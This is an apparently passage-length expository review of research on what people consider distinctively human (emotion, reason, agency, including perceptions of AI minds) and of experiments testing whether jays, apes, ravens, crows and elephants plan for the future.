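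The two dimensions also overlap. Hunger belonged almost entirely to experience and self-control almost entirely to agency, but planning had a fair association with experience (0.55, against 0.82 with agency), and thought and joy were split almost evenly between the two. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argue that it was premature to conclude that people recognise just two kinds of mental capacity. In four studies they found three, which they called body, heart and mind. Each included some of what Gray and colleagues had called experience and some of what they had called agency. If Weisman and colleagues are right, people don't divide mental life into feeling and reasoning as neatly as the claim does.

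### Unique to humans or central to human nature

A trait can be central to being human without being unique to humans. Haslam (2006), in *Dehumanization*, compares such traits to wings, which are central to being a bird but not unique to birds. He and his colleagues asked people to rate whether personality traits were exclusively human and whether they were aspects of human nature. In three studies, the two ratings were either unrelated or slightly negatively correlated, which suggests that people distinguish between the two ideas.

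The traits that people considered unique to humans involved refinement, morality and higher thinking, and people thought these appear late in childhood and vary from one person to another. The traits they considered part of human nature had more to do with warmth, emotion, curiosity and drive, and they thought these appear early and are found everywhere. *Human, or Less than Human?*, an In-Mind article from Haslam's research group, gives examples of all four combinations. People see imagination as both unique to humans and part of human nature, politeness as only unique to humans, curiosity as only part of human nature, and timidity as neither.

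People often disagree about whether reason or love makes us human, but they may mean different things by it. One may mean that other animals lack reason, and the other that a person without love would be badly incomplete. The claim that reason distinguishes human minds is about what only humans have, so thinking that a life without feeling would hardly be human is not in itself a reason to reject it.

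### Emotions that people think only humans have

But people think some emotions are unique to humans. Demoulin, Rodriguez Torres and colleagues (2004), in *Emotional prejudice can lead to infra-humanisation*, describe a study in which students in Belgium and Tenerife listed the features that best define human nature. Intelligence came first, followed by *sentiments* (in Spanish, *sentimientos*) and then language. The French word *sentiments* covers the emotions that speakers think only humans have. Students hardly ever listed *émotion*, which covers the emotions that speakers think humans share with animals.

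The researchers asked people in Belgium, Spain and the United States to rate emotion words. Respondents thought that animals share anger, fear, surprise and happiness, but that only humans feel love, hope, guilt and shame. They also thought that the uniquely human emotions are less intense and less visible, develop later in life, and depend more on thought and morality.

That last rating fits Boyle's view that reason transforms the rest of the human mind, including emotion. Guilt, for example, seems to require thinking that one has done something wrong, so an animal that couldn't think that couldn't feel guilty.

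Leyens, Paladino and colleagues (2000), in *The emotional side of prejudice*, proposed that people use uniquely human emotions to set their own group above others. They called the effect infrahumanization, meaning that people see outsiders as slightly less human than themselves. In early studies comparing students from the Canary Islands and mainland Spain, participants attributed more uniquely human emotions to their own group, but not more emotions such as fear and anger. The effect extended to unpleasant emotions like remorse, which seemed to rule out simple favouritism, because saying that a group feels more remorse does not flatter it.

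But remorse, though unpleasant to feel, reflects well on the person who feels it. Enock, Tipper and Over (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, tested whether this explained the effect in 13 experiments with 1,690 people. In the first six, participants rated their own group and another group on emotions like those in the earlier studies. For example, Christians rated Muslims, and people who accepted climate change rated people who denied it. These experiments partly replicated the earlier result, but participants also attributed less of the emotions that humans share with animals to some of the other groups.

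The next six experiments included unattractive emotions that people think are just as human, such as arrogance, contempt and scorn. Participants now said that the other group felt more of these than their own did. The same general pattern appeared in the last experiment, which used new groups that participants believed were based on a dot-counting task. Favouritism explains these results better than the idea that people deny outsiders human emotions, which is hard to reconcile with crediting them with extra arrogance.

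Enock and colleagues' criticism concerns how people see other groups and does not challenge the finding that people think some emotions are only human. Their own raters' answers supported that finding, with nostalgia and optimism rated among the most human emotions and fear and surprise among the least. But love and tenderness, which were rated as distinctively human in Demoulin's study, scored low enough in the later one for the researchers to use them as examples of emotions shared with animals. Because ratings of even love differed between the studies, such ratings are not much of a guide to what animals feel.

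### Comparing humans with animals and with machines

People name different traits as distinctively human depending on whether they compare humans with animals or with machines. According to In-Mind, Haslam's group found that people in three countries thought animals lack refinement and reason, and robots lack emotion and desire. Haslam cites the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who reported in 1984 that many adults thought computers lacked the essence of human nature, by which they meant things like emotion, intuition and soul.

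Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (2023) describes how the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether thinking about machines changes what people consider essential to being human. Santoro and Monin listed ten traits that humans share with AI and ten that seemed distinctive of humans, then checked the lists with 200 people. The shared list included using logic, using language, remembering things and forecasting the future. The distinctive list included feeling love, feeling happy, having desires, holding beliefs and being moral. About 800 other people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable abilities of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential to being human than those who read about trees did.

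However, participants did not rate logic or forecasting as less essential, which surprised the researchers. The list of distinctive traits also includes beliefs and morality as well as emotions. The experiment therefore shows that people emphasise different traits depending on what they compare humans with, not that they gave up on reason in favour of emotion. Most people would also say that a dog has happiness and desires, so these traits could distinguish us from machines but not from animals.

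Santoro and Monin ran their studies shortly before ChatGPT became widely known, according to their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. A later study by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found that after exposure to language models (the systems behind chatbots), people considered mental attributes less unique to humans and gave their own minds higher ratings. This need not contradict Santoro and Monin's result, because a trait can become less unique without becoming less essential, as Haslam's distinction predicts.

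People are still reluctant to credit machines with feeling. *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions* used the body, heart and mind scheme, and found that people credited language models most readily with capacities of the mind, then the heart, then the body. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), respondents rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They also rated the agency of AI systems in general, including planning, between that of inanimate objects and ants. They probably did not think ants are better at making plans than AI systems, so they may have been rating whether there is really someone doing the planning. If so, earlier ratings of animals' agency might also reflect more than how well people think animals plan.

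### What researchers think about animal emotions

Researchers who study animals have better grounds for an opinion. *Animal emotions and consciousness* (Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 100 of them, mostly behavioural ecologists, evolutionary biologists and neuroscientists. It asked which animals have emotions that shape their behaviour, and how confident respondents were in their answers, on a scale from 1 to 5.

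| Group of animals | Researchers who said that most or all have emotions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Non-human primates | 98% | 4.5 |
| Other mammals | 89% | 4.2 |
| Birds | 78% | 3.7 |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | 72% | 3.2 |
| Fish | 53% | 2.9 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 49% | 2.8 |
| Insects | 25% | 2.5 |
| Other invertebrates | 21% | 2.4 |

Fewer researchers thought that animals are conscious, which the survey defined as being aware of one's own existence. Even so, 92% thought that most or all non-human primates are conscious, and 73% thought the same of most or all other mammals.

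The survey had only 100 respondents, 45 of whom were graduate students. Zipple and colleagues recruited them all through university departments and Twitter, so people interested in animal emotions were probably more likely to answer. That could have inflated the percentages, though it seems unlikely to explain the near-unanimity about primates. The survey asked about emotions and consciousness, not planning, so this agreement supports only the emotion half of the claim.

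Respondents tended to answer no when they were unsure. One who denied consciousness to every nonhuman animal explained, "I'm a scientist, I don't guess." Respondents' confidence fell almost exactly in step with the percentage who attributed emotions to each group, and very few were confident that any group lacked emotions. The low figures for insects are therefore not evidence that researchers believe insects have no emotions.

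Respondents also admitted to relying on features they thought irrelevant. Although 81% said that an animal need not be closely related to humans to have emotions, 68% said that closeness had influenced their answers. Respondents were much more willing to attribute emotions to octopuses and their relatives than to other invertebrates, even though only two respondents studied them. Zipple and colleagues wonder whether films like *My Octopus Teacher* influenced these answers.

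Of the 81 researchers who defined emotion, just over half mentioned conscious experience or something like it, but they were no less likely than the others to credit animals with emotions. Sixty-four percent of respondents thought that advanced cognitive abilities were at least somewhat necessary for emotion. If they are right, an animal with emotions must also be capable of some fairly sophisticated thinking, which makes it harder to contrast emotion with reason.

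Most of the researchers surveyed thought evidence could settle which animals have emotions. 38% said existing methods could already measure animal emotions, another 52% expected future methods to do so, and 11% thought it would never be possible.

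## Experiments in which animals save tools or food for later

In most experiments on animal planning, an animal gets a chance to put aside something that is useless now, such as a tool for an apparatus it can't yet reach, and the experimenters see whether it saves the right thing. Jays, apes, ravens and crows have all passed such tests. Researchers disagree about whether the animals passed by planning or because they had learned from earlier rewards what to pick up.

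### Jays storing food for the next morning

Jays hide food and come back for it hours, days or months later, a behavior biologists call caching. Caching may be instinctive, so a jay would give better evidence of planning if it changed what it cached, or where, to suit a particular future situation.

In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and two colleagues tested whether eight western scrub-jays would store food where they were likely to need it later. For six days each jay spent the first two hours of the morning in one of two compartments, one that always had breakfast and one that never did. The jays could eat freely for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening they got pine nuts and, for the only time in the experiment, could cache them in both compartments. They hid more nuts in the compartment that never had breakfast.

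In a second version, the jays got breakfast in both compartments, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. According to Live Science's *Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead*, the jays buried peanuts in the kibble compartment and kibble in the peanut compartment.

The same laboratory tested the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly. A jay that has eaten its fill of one food loses interest in that food but still wants others. In 2007 Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Clayton used this to make scrub-jays want one food when they cached and a different food when they returned to their caches. The jays cached the food they would want later, even though they had little desire for it when they cached it. Lucy Cheke and Clayton later reported similar results in Eurasian jays.

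Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, describe two ways to explain these results without planning. One is that jays learn when they recover their food. A jay that finds the food it wants may remember hiding it and become more inclined to hide that food there again. Correia's jays could have learned this from the first of their several rounds of caching and recovery, but Raby's jays could not, because they cached only once and had never recovered anything from those compartments.

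The other explanation, compensatory caching, does account for the behavior of Raby's jays. Jays may tend to hide a food in places where they haven't found it before, which would spread out their supplies and protect them against thieves that raid only one kind of food. A jay with this tendency would put peanuts in the kibble compartment without thinking ahead to breakfast.

Planning alone would explain all the results, whereas the other two explanations would have to be combined to do so. This favours planning, but not strongly, because the same bird could easily have both tendencies.

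Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which planning and compensatory caching would lead to opposite choices. On nine mornings, Eurasian jays visited compartments A, B and C in rotation, one each morning, and found food every second day. By day 9, a jay that had found nothing on day 1 had found food once in A, twice in B and once in C. If the pattern continued, there would be food in A on day 10, nothing in B on day 11 and food in C on day 12. A jay that planned ahead should therefore cache in B, while one that was compensating should avoid B because it had found food there most often.

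The results from the six jays tested supported neither planning nor compensatory caching. One jay, Quito, put 9 nuts in one compartment and 8 in each of the others. When the researchers compared statistical models of the results, the model in which the compartment made no difference had a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for planning. An earlier version of the experiment with two kinds of food also supported neither explanation, and the jays seemed to follow their individual tastes.

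This is weak evidence against planning. Each jay had only one test, and its visits to the compartments lasted 15 minutes, compared with two hours for Raby's scrub-jays. The pattern was also much harder to pick up, and many people would probably miss it. Amodio and colleagues conclude only that their results are inconsistent with very large effects of either kind.

### A model of caching without foresight

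Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, asked whether simulated birds with no foresight could reproduce the published results. Each simulated bird has a level of hunger for each food and a memory of what it hid, where, and how long ago. It also has a preference for caching each food in each place, which changes in two ways:

- When the bird is hungry for a food, its preference for caching that food in the places available to it slowly rises.
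- When the bird goes back to a cache and finds good food, its preference for caching that food there rises. If the food is rotten or missing, the preference falls.

The first rule can explain the breakfast experiment. A bird that spends hungry mornings in one compartment comes to prefer caching there, and by the sixth evening it hides more nuts there than in the other compartment. The second rule explains an experiment in which researchers secretly moved jays' worms from one tray to another. The jays then cached mostly in the tray where the worms had turned up, and so did the simulated birds.

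Brea and colleagues fitted the model to 28 experiments. With as many simulated birds as real ones, it reproduced the most important statistical results about half the time. With ten times as many birds, it reproduced 85–90% of them. They also built a rival model with a simple version of mental time travel, in which a bird replays past sequences of events before deciding where to cache, but it did no better.

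The model shows that jays could have produced these results without foresight, but not that they did. The researchers adjusted the model's settings separately for each experiment, which makes a good fit easier to get, and no single group of settings could capture the differences between experiments. Replaying the past is also only one way a bird might imagine the future. Brea and colleagues have proposed a new experiment in which their two models should give different results.

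The simulations also suggest that many caching experiments used too few birds. An attempt to repeat the breakfast experiment with six Canada jays failed, and Brea and colleagues think six birds may have been too few to show the effect.

### Apes saving tools

Jays specialize in storing food, so even if they do plan, they might do so only when caching it. Experiments with tools avoid this problem.

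Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, tested bonobos and orangutans. They began by training five of each, according to *Apes Able to Think Ahead* (2006). An ape first learned to use a particular tool to get food out of an apparatus. Later it came into the room and found the apparatus blocked and several objects, only some of which would work as tools. After a few minutes it had to go to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed any objects it had left behind. An hour later it could return and use the apparatus, but it could get the food only if it had taken a suitable tool with it and brought it back.

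The apes did this more often than expected by chance. They also did it when they had to keep the tool overnight, for 14 hours. In a third experiment they needed a hook to reach a bottle, and they succeeded even though they couldn't see the apparatus when they chose the hook.

Mulcahy and Call then tested whether the apes had just learned that carrying the tool brings food. In a fourth experiment, an ape that came back with the tool got the food without having to use it. If that link were all the apes had learned, they should have done as well as before. But Science News' *Mental Leap* reported that two of the four apes never brought the tool and the other two seldom did.

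Apes also make tools ahead of time. Bräuer and Call (2015), in *Apes produce tools for future use*, gave chimpanzees, orangutans and bonobos access to a baited apparatus for only a short period, so it helped to have tools ready. Depending on the condition, they needed eight tools, one or none. The apes prepared tools in advance. An ape can't be attracted by the sight of a tool it hasn't made yet, but it might have learned to find making tools rewarding.

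### Ravens saving tools and tokens

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, ran similar tests on five hand-raised ravens. They chose two tasks that ravens don't perform in the wild. In one, a raven had to drop a stone of the right size into a box to release food. In the other, it had to trade a token (a bottle cap) to a person for food. Four ravens took part in each task, because one was too scared of the box and another had not been trained to barter.

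The ravens first learned what the stone and the token were for, in five practice trials with the stone and 35 with the token. They could also find out that some other objects were useless. Next they saw the box with food in it but had no stone, or met the person asking for a token but had none. An hour later, in a different place, they could choose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. They then had to wait 15 minutes, or 17 hours in another experiment, before they could use what they had chosen.

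In two of the experiments, the tray also held a small treat that the raven could eat at once. The raven could get better food with the stone or token, but in one of these experiments it had to wait 15 minutes for it. When the tray held a treat but no stone or token, the ravens always took the treat.

| Experiment | Wait before use | Treat on the tray? | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
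| 1 | 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 2 | 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 3 | 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 (74%) | 41 of 56 (73%) |
| 4 | None | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The researchers ran fewer trials with the stone after the first experiment, partly because one raven invented a way to open the box without it and they had to drop her from that task.

To succeed, a raven has to choose the right object, keep it and use it. In the first experiment, the ravens exchanged 78% of the tokens they had chosen. They did better after the 17-hour wait, choosing and using the stone in 89% of trials and the token in 96%.

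Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens can plan about as well as apes, and not only when storing food. If ravens do plan, the ability probably evolved separately in birds, because the last common ancestor of ravens and apes lived about 320 million years ago and monkeys have failed similar tests.

### The objection that training made the object valuable

Conditioned reinforcement might explain these results. Before each test, the ape or raven had learned that one object brought food, so the animal may have chosen and kept that object just because it had come to like it.

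Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf raised this objection to the raven experiments in 2017. In *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, Hampton (2019) also argued that the experiments do not demonstrate planning and called for tests designed to rule out other explanations.

An experiment with children supports the objection. Psychologists call tasks like these "spoon tests", after a folktale about a girl who dreams that she misses a pudding because she has no spoon, and takes one to bed the next night. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which children saw a problem and then chose between two objects they had come to value, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at random, even though they could remember which problem they had seen. In the usual version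 only one object is valuable, so a child or a raven could pass by choosing the object it liked best.

### Lind's simulation of the ape and raven experiments

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the ape and raven experiments to see whether associative learning could produce the same results. The simulated animals can't imagine the future. They store two kinds of value:

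- *v* is the value of making a particular response to a particular stimulus, such as picking up a stone when one sees it.
- *w* is the value that a stimulus has gained by coming before something good. This is conditioned reinforcement.

Each stimulus also has an inborn value, *u*, which is high for food and zero for a stone. When an animal sees a stimulus, responds to it and then meets the next stimulus, both stored values change:

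Δ*v* = *α*(*u* + *w* − *v*)

Δ*w* = *α*(*u* + *w* − *w*_old)

Here *u* and *w* belong to the next stimulus, while *v* and *w*_old are the current stored values for the response and the first stimulus. Both stored values move part of the way towards the value of the next stimulus, and the learning rate, *α*, sets how far.

Lind set *α* at 0.2 and the value of the food at 6. The box comes directly before the food. If its learned value starts at 0, and we ignore the small penalty Lind gave each action, the first trial adds 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. The gap is now 4.8, so the second trial adds 0.96, for a total of 2.16. After five trials the box has a value of about 4.0.

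Picking up the stone leads to the box, so the value of picking it up also rises, although food never follows directly. It rises more slowly because the box has to gain value first. Lind gave every response a starting value of 1. By the same arithmetic, five trials raise the value of picking up the stone to only about 1.9, while 35 trials, the number the ravens had with the token, would raise it to almost 6.

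The values of the available responses then determine how likely the animal is to choose each one:

Probability of a response = exp(*β* × its value) ÷ the sum of exp(*β* × value) for all available responses

If *β* is 0, the animal chooses at random, and if *β* is large, it nearly always chooses the response with the highest value. Lind set *β* at 1. Suppose picking up the stone has a value of 4 and picking up each of the three useless objects has a value of 1. The probability that the animal chooses the stone is then *e*⁴ ÷ (*e*⁴ + 3*e*), which is 54.6 ÷ 62.8, or about 87%. If all four values were equal, it would be 25%.

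The wait makes little difference to this choice because animals remember what they have learned about rewards for a long time. A raven that has learned to trade tokens, for example, still remembers how the next day.

Lind simulated 500 animals, with roughly the same number of trials as in the experiments. The simulated animals chose the useful objects well above chance. The simulated ravens also did better than the simulated apes, as the real ones had. The ravens had more training than the apes, and they had already learned that the other objects were useless.

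The simulated ravens even showed something like self-control. They usually passed up the treat, which Lind had given a value of 2, because training had made the token worth much more to them. On this account, a raven that ignores a treat may simply want the token more, without having to resist temptation.

Lind also ran the simulation without *w*, and it failed. Picking up the stone leads to the box, but the box's inborn value is zero, and without *w* it can't gain any. The value of picking up the stone therefore never rises, and the simulated ravens learn to take the treat when there is one on the tray. This version leaves out conditioned reinforcement, so it represents only the simplest kind of associative learning. Lind complains that researchers often rule out that kind and conclude that they have ruled out all associative learning.

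The full model fits some of the results poorly. The real ravens chose the stone more often than the simulated ones did. Lind suggests this is because the real ravens had long experience of people, objects and experiments, while the simulated ravens started with none. The real ravens also chose the token less often when there was a treat on the tray, and this drop was smaller in the simulation.

The model fits worst in the fourth ape experiment, in which the apes got food for bringing back the tool without having to use it. Real apes brought the tool in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than in the simulation. Mulcahy and Call ran this experiment to rule out conditioning, so the poor fit matters. Lind replies that learning could still explain the result, because using the tool had brought food at once in the earlier experiments, while here the food came long after the ape had picked up the tool and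 had no obvious connection with it. That may be right, but the model as Lind ran it did not predict the result.

Even a close match would not show that ravens learn in this way, because planning predicts most of the same results. A raven that pictured the box and planned to open it would also choose the stone. Lind also had to guess some important unmeasured numbers, such as how much more the ravens liked the better food than the treat. Lind concludes only that associative learning cannot be ruled out. This undermines the claim that these experiments demonstrate planning, but it does not show how the animals solved the tasks.

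### Replies to the objection

Osvath and Kabadayi answered their critics in a 2018 letter called "Contrary to the gospel, ravens do plan flexibly". They defined flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in areas where the animal has no natural predisposition. Lind points out that the simulated animals meet this definition even though they rely only on learned values, since they choose a stone when the box is out of sight. The definition seems too weak because it doesn't require the animal to represent the outcome it is acting for.

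Kabadayi and Osvath make better arguments in their original paper. One is based on the ravens' first trials, when they couldn't yet have learned from the test. The five ravens had eight first trials in total, since three of them did both tasks. They chose the right object in all eight and then used it in six. The researchers take this as evidence that the ravens were not acting out of habit.

The ravens succeeded on the first trial, so they could not have learned during the test to choose and save the object. They could still have come to value it during training, which ended before that trial. Lind's model predicts that a raven with 35 practice trials will choose the token the first time it sees the tray. The ravens also hid the objects while they waited, which they had never done with them before. This could be foresight, but ravens habitually hide food and may also hide other things they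 value.

Kabadayi and Osvath's other argument is based on the fourth experiment, in which the ravens could use the object straight away. If a raven wanted the stone only for its own sake, it should choose it equally often whether it had to wait or not. The ravens chose the useful object about 73% of the time when they had to wait and every time when they didn't. The researchers infer that the ravens took the delay into account.

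However, the fourth experiment came last, so the ravens had had more practice. They also got food at once every time they chose correctly, which would have strengthened their preference for the object. Lind's simulated ravens improved in the same way, although they had no information about how long the wait would be. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the delay from the effects of practice and quicker rewards, though real ravens may still take the delay into account.

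Defenders of planning have a different reply, based on evidence from apes. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, discuss an earlier study by Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck, who trained chimpanzees extensively to exchange an object for food. The chimpanzees understood the exchange, but they failed to collect the object when they had to wait an hour to trade it. If apes always picked up whatever had brought them the most food, these chimpanzees should have collected it.

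Osvath and Persson ran a similar test with two chimpanzees and two orangutans. The apes needed only 5 to 14 training trials to learn which object a person would trade for food. Both species then saved the object for a later exchange. The amount of training doesn't seem to matter most, since these apes succeeded after light training and others failed after heavy training.

This is a fair objection to a crude version of the object-value explanation, but it is weaker against a version in which an object's value depends on the situation. A token might be attractive only when there is someone to trade with. Osvath and Persson suggest that a person's presence could remind an ape of the exchange. In one of their conditions a person held out the tray, though in another the apes chose with nobody there. It is hard to say why these apes succeeded where the earlier chimpanzees had failed, because there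 were only four of them and some had already taken part in other experiments.

### New Caledonian crows and the choice between useful tools

The object-value explanation is hard to test when only one object on the tray has ever been useful. A better test would offer several useful objects and change which one the animal will need, so that an animal that always takes its favourite would often choose the wrong one.

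Boeckle and colleagues ran such a test with New Caledonian crows. The team included researchers from both sides of the dispute, among them Clayton, Taylor and Suddendorf, and registered the design in advance. The crows first learned to use three tools, each with its own apparatus: a stick to push food out of a tube, a stone to drop onto a platform to release food, and a hook to put into a dispenser.

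The crows then learned the order of events, using only the tube and the stick. A crow saw the tube with food in it for one minute and moved to another compartment. Five minutes later, it could choose one item from a box that held a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and some food. Ten minutes after that, it could go back to the tube with whatever it had chosen. The stick was the best choice when the tube contained meat and the box contained apple, which the crows liked less. When the foods were swapped, the best choice was to take the meat at once. The crows that learned this took about 22 trials on average.

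In the test, the crows saw either the platform or the dispenser instead of the tube. They had never gone through this procedure with either one. They needed the stone on some trials and the hook on others, but never the stick. If they simply chose the tool that had most often brought them food in this procedure, they would take the stick and be wrong every time.

Nine crows started training, but only four reached the test. Each of the four had ten trials, and a crow picking at random among the five items would choose correctly about twice. They scored 9, 7, 7 and 3, and the first three scores are well above chance. The crows didn't improve over the ten trials, so they don't seem to have learned the answers during the test.

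One weakness is that the crows never chose the apple or the ball in the test. They may have learned to ignore both and chosen only among the three tools, which would make them right a third of the time by luck. Boeckle and colleagues repeated their analysis on that assumption, and the same three crows still did better than chance.

These results are strong evidence that the crows did not just take the tool they valued most. The stone was the right choice on one trial and wrong on the next, so no fixed ranking of the tools would have produced scores of 7 or 9. Lind's simulated apes and ravens never faced this problem, because the same object was correct throughout each task.

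A more complicated associative explanation may still be possible. During training, the crows had learned to associate the stone with the platform and the hook with the dispenser. Five minutes after seeing the platform, a crow might still remember it, and the memory might make the stone more attractive than the other tools. The crow would then be choosing based on what it had just seen, without thinking about what it would do ten minutes later. Boeckle and colleagues consider associative learning unlikely, partly because of the gaps between seeing the apparatus, choosing a tool and getting the food, but they accept that they cannot completely rule it out.

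They suggest a control in which the experimenters show a crow the apparatus, then remove or destroy it while the crow watches. If the memory of the platform merely makes the stone attractive, the crow should still take the stone. A crow that chooses the stone because it expects to use it should take the apple instead.

Even passing that test would not refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis that animals cannot act for a need they don't yet feel, since the crows presumably wanted the meat already. The best evidence against the hypothesis still comes from the jays, but Brea and colleagues' model can reproduce the jays' behaviour without foresight.

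## Experiments on preparing for more than one possible future

An animal that saves a tool needs to expect only one outcome, because its training has taught it how the apparatus works. Seed and Dickerson (2016) argue in *Future thinking* that this kind of training removes the uncertainty that is typical of the future. People often prepare for several outcomes at once, for example by packing both a raincoat and sunglasses when they can't tell what the weather will be.

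Preparing for more than one possible future is called contingency planning. It is a stricter test of planning than saving a tool for later because the planner has to recognize that either of two incompatible outcomes could happen. Someone who was sure it would rain, for example, would pack an umbrella but no sunglasses.

In another way, the experiments on contingency planning are less demanding. The animal prepares for something that will happen within seconds, right in front of it, to get food it already wants, so an ape could pass these tests without being able to plan for tomorrow.

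### The forked tube

In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf published a test that needs almost no instructions. An experimenter drops a reward into the top of a tube shaped like an upside-down Y and secretly controls which of the two exits it leaves by. The child or ape watches several drops, then tries to catch the reward, which rolls away if they miss. Covering one exit works about half the time, while covering both should work every time.

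Redshaw, Leamy and colleagues (2018) report in *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future outcomes* that most four-year-olds covered both exits on the first trial and kept doing so. All the two-year-olds and many of the three-year-olds covered only one exit on the first trial. Many of these younger children who later covered both exits went back to covering one.

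The apes did about as well as the two-year-olds. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the three chimpanzees and five orangutans covered both exits on the first trial, though two chimpanzees and one orangutan did so at least once later. The most successful chimpanzee covered both on 34 of 84 trials, including 13 in a row, but did not keep doing so.

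Redshaw and Suddendorf took these relapses as a sign that the apes had not understood the problem. Someone who realises that two hands always work has little reason to go back to using one. Suddendorf, Watson and colleagues (2020) later found no evidence that spider monkeys, capuchins or baboons could prepare for both outcomes either, but they tested only four monkeys.

It is unclear what kind of thinking the task requires. Redshaw and Suddendorf suggested that a child might expect the ball on the left, realise that this expectation could be wrong, and so cover the right as well. This would be a simple form of reflection, but Seed and Dickerson doubt that the task requires it. They note that apes who are unsure which of two cups holds more food sometimes point to both, and the apes may do this without thinking about their own expectations.

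### Other reasons for failing

An ape might understand that the food could come out of either exit and still cover only one, for example because using two hands may be awkward. Redshaw and colleagues tested this explanation in 32 children aged two and a half by adding a double tube, two separate tubes side by side. The experimenter dropped a ball down each tube at once, so the children again needed both hands, but there was no uncertainty about where the balls would come out.

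Of the 16 children who started with the forked tube, 10 never covered both exits and only 2 did so on every trial. When they moved on to the double tube, 12 covered both exits every time. They could use both hands, so their difficulty with the forked tube was not physical.

The same comparison gave a less clear result with chimpanzees. Lambert and Osvath (2018), in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, found that chimpanzees seldom used both hands even when two rewards were certain to fall. They did so in 24.4% of trials with two certain rewards and 3.4% of trials with one uncertain reward, according to Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*. The low rate with two certain rewards suggests that chimpanzees find the action unnatural or see little need for it, since one hand was enough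 to get some food. The even lower rate with one uncertain reward suggests that uncertainty was a further problem, although seeing two pieces of food might also prompt an ape to put out two hands.

A child or ape may also fail because it doesn't think of covering both exits. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe (2024), in *Three-year-olds' ability to plan for mutually exclusive future possibilities*, showed children videos of one adult covering both exits and another covering only one. Both adults caught the marble every time, so the children could not tell from the results which method was better. After watching, three-year-olds did about as well as four-year-olds at choosing the adult who would catch the marble "for sure" and at catching it themselves. If three-year-olds can understand the problem without coming up with the solution themselves, the same could be true of apes.

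Low stakes seem unlikely to be the whole reason apes fail to cover both exits. An ape that covers one exit still gets food on half the trials, and the next piece comes soon, so a mistake may matter too little to the ape. But in the 2016 study, the experimenters also tried making the food fall from whichever exit the ape had left uncovered, so that an ape using one hand got nothing. According to Redshaw and colleagues, the apes still did poorly.

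Some apes may not understand how objects move through tubes. Seed and Dickerson note that chimpanzees and young children often expect food dropped into a bent tube to fall straight down. The apes in the 2016 study did not put their hands directly below the opening, which is evidence against their making that mistake, but they may still have poorly understood where the food could go.

Weak inhibition is a less convincing explanation. An ape that impulsively reaches for one exit can still cover the other with its free hand, without suppressing the first reach. Poor inhibition seems more likely to make an ape pass by accident, because the ape might reach for every place where food could appear.

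### Elephants

Hope and colleagues gave the forked tube to 12 Asian elephants in Thailand. An elephant could cover both openings only by putting the tip of its trunk under one and curling the rest under the other. Each elephant had about 180 trials alone and about 180 with a partner, except for one pair that had extra trials.

Eight elephants covered both openings at least once, but only one, a 16-year-old called Nammei, did so repeatedly. She covered both on 89 of her 299 solo trials, including 28 in a row. She first did this after 205 trials, some alone and some with her partner. From then on she got the food in 61.5% of her solo trials, significantly more than the 50% she could expect from covering one opening.

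Hope and colleagues think Nammei probably learned by trial and error. She already tended to curl her trunk, and usually put the tip under the left opening, where the curl caught nothing. When she put the tip under the right opening instead, the curl covered the left one. She first did this while standing on the right, next to her partner, so she may have found the solution by accident.

The other elephants' failures are weak evidence that they couldn't imagine both outcomes. Even Nammei caught the food only about half the time when it fell into the curl of her trunk. A three-tonne animal may also care little about a few more small pieces of apple. Over time the elephants switched sides less often, perhaps because they had realised they couldn't predict where the food would fall or had settled into a habit.

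### Chimpanzees protecting two rewards

In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023) put two tilting platforms in front of each of 15 chimpanzees, with a piece of food on each platform. A human competitor dropped a stone through a tube above the platforms. If the stone hit a platform that the chimpanzee wasn't holding steady, the food rolled away to the human. The chimpanzees had practised holding both platforms beforehand, so they did not have to invent a new action.

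In one condition, the tube was straight, with its only exit above one platform, so the chimpanzee could know which piece of food was at risk. In the other, the tube was forked, so the stone could hit either platform. The chimpanzees held both platforms on 73% of trials with the forked tube and 49% with the straight one. They did not improve significantly over the trials, and losing food on one trial did not make them more likely to hold both platforms on the next. This makes it less likely that they learned to do this during the test.

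In their 2024 comment, Redshaw and Suddendorf object that the chimpanzees often held both platforms when only one was in danger, so doing this need not involve any thought about possibilities. On the first trial, eight chimpanzees held both platforms under the forked tube and seven did so under the straight one. But holding a second platform takes a chimpanzee almost no effort, so it is not clearly a mistake. One trial per animal is also too few to show a difference of the size Engelmann and colleagues found overall.

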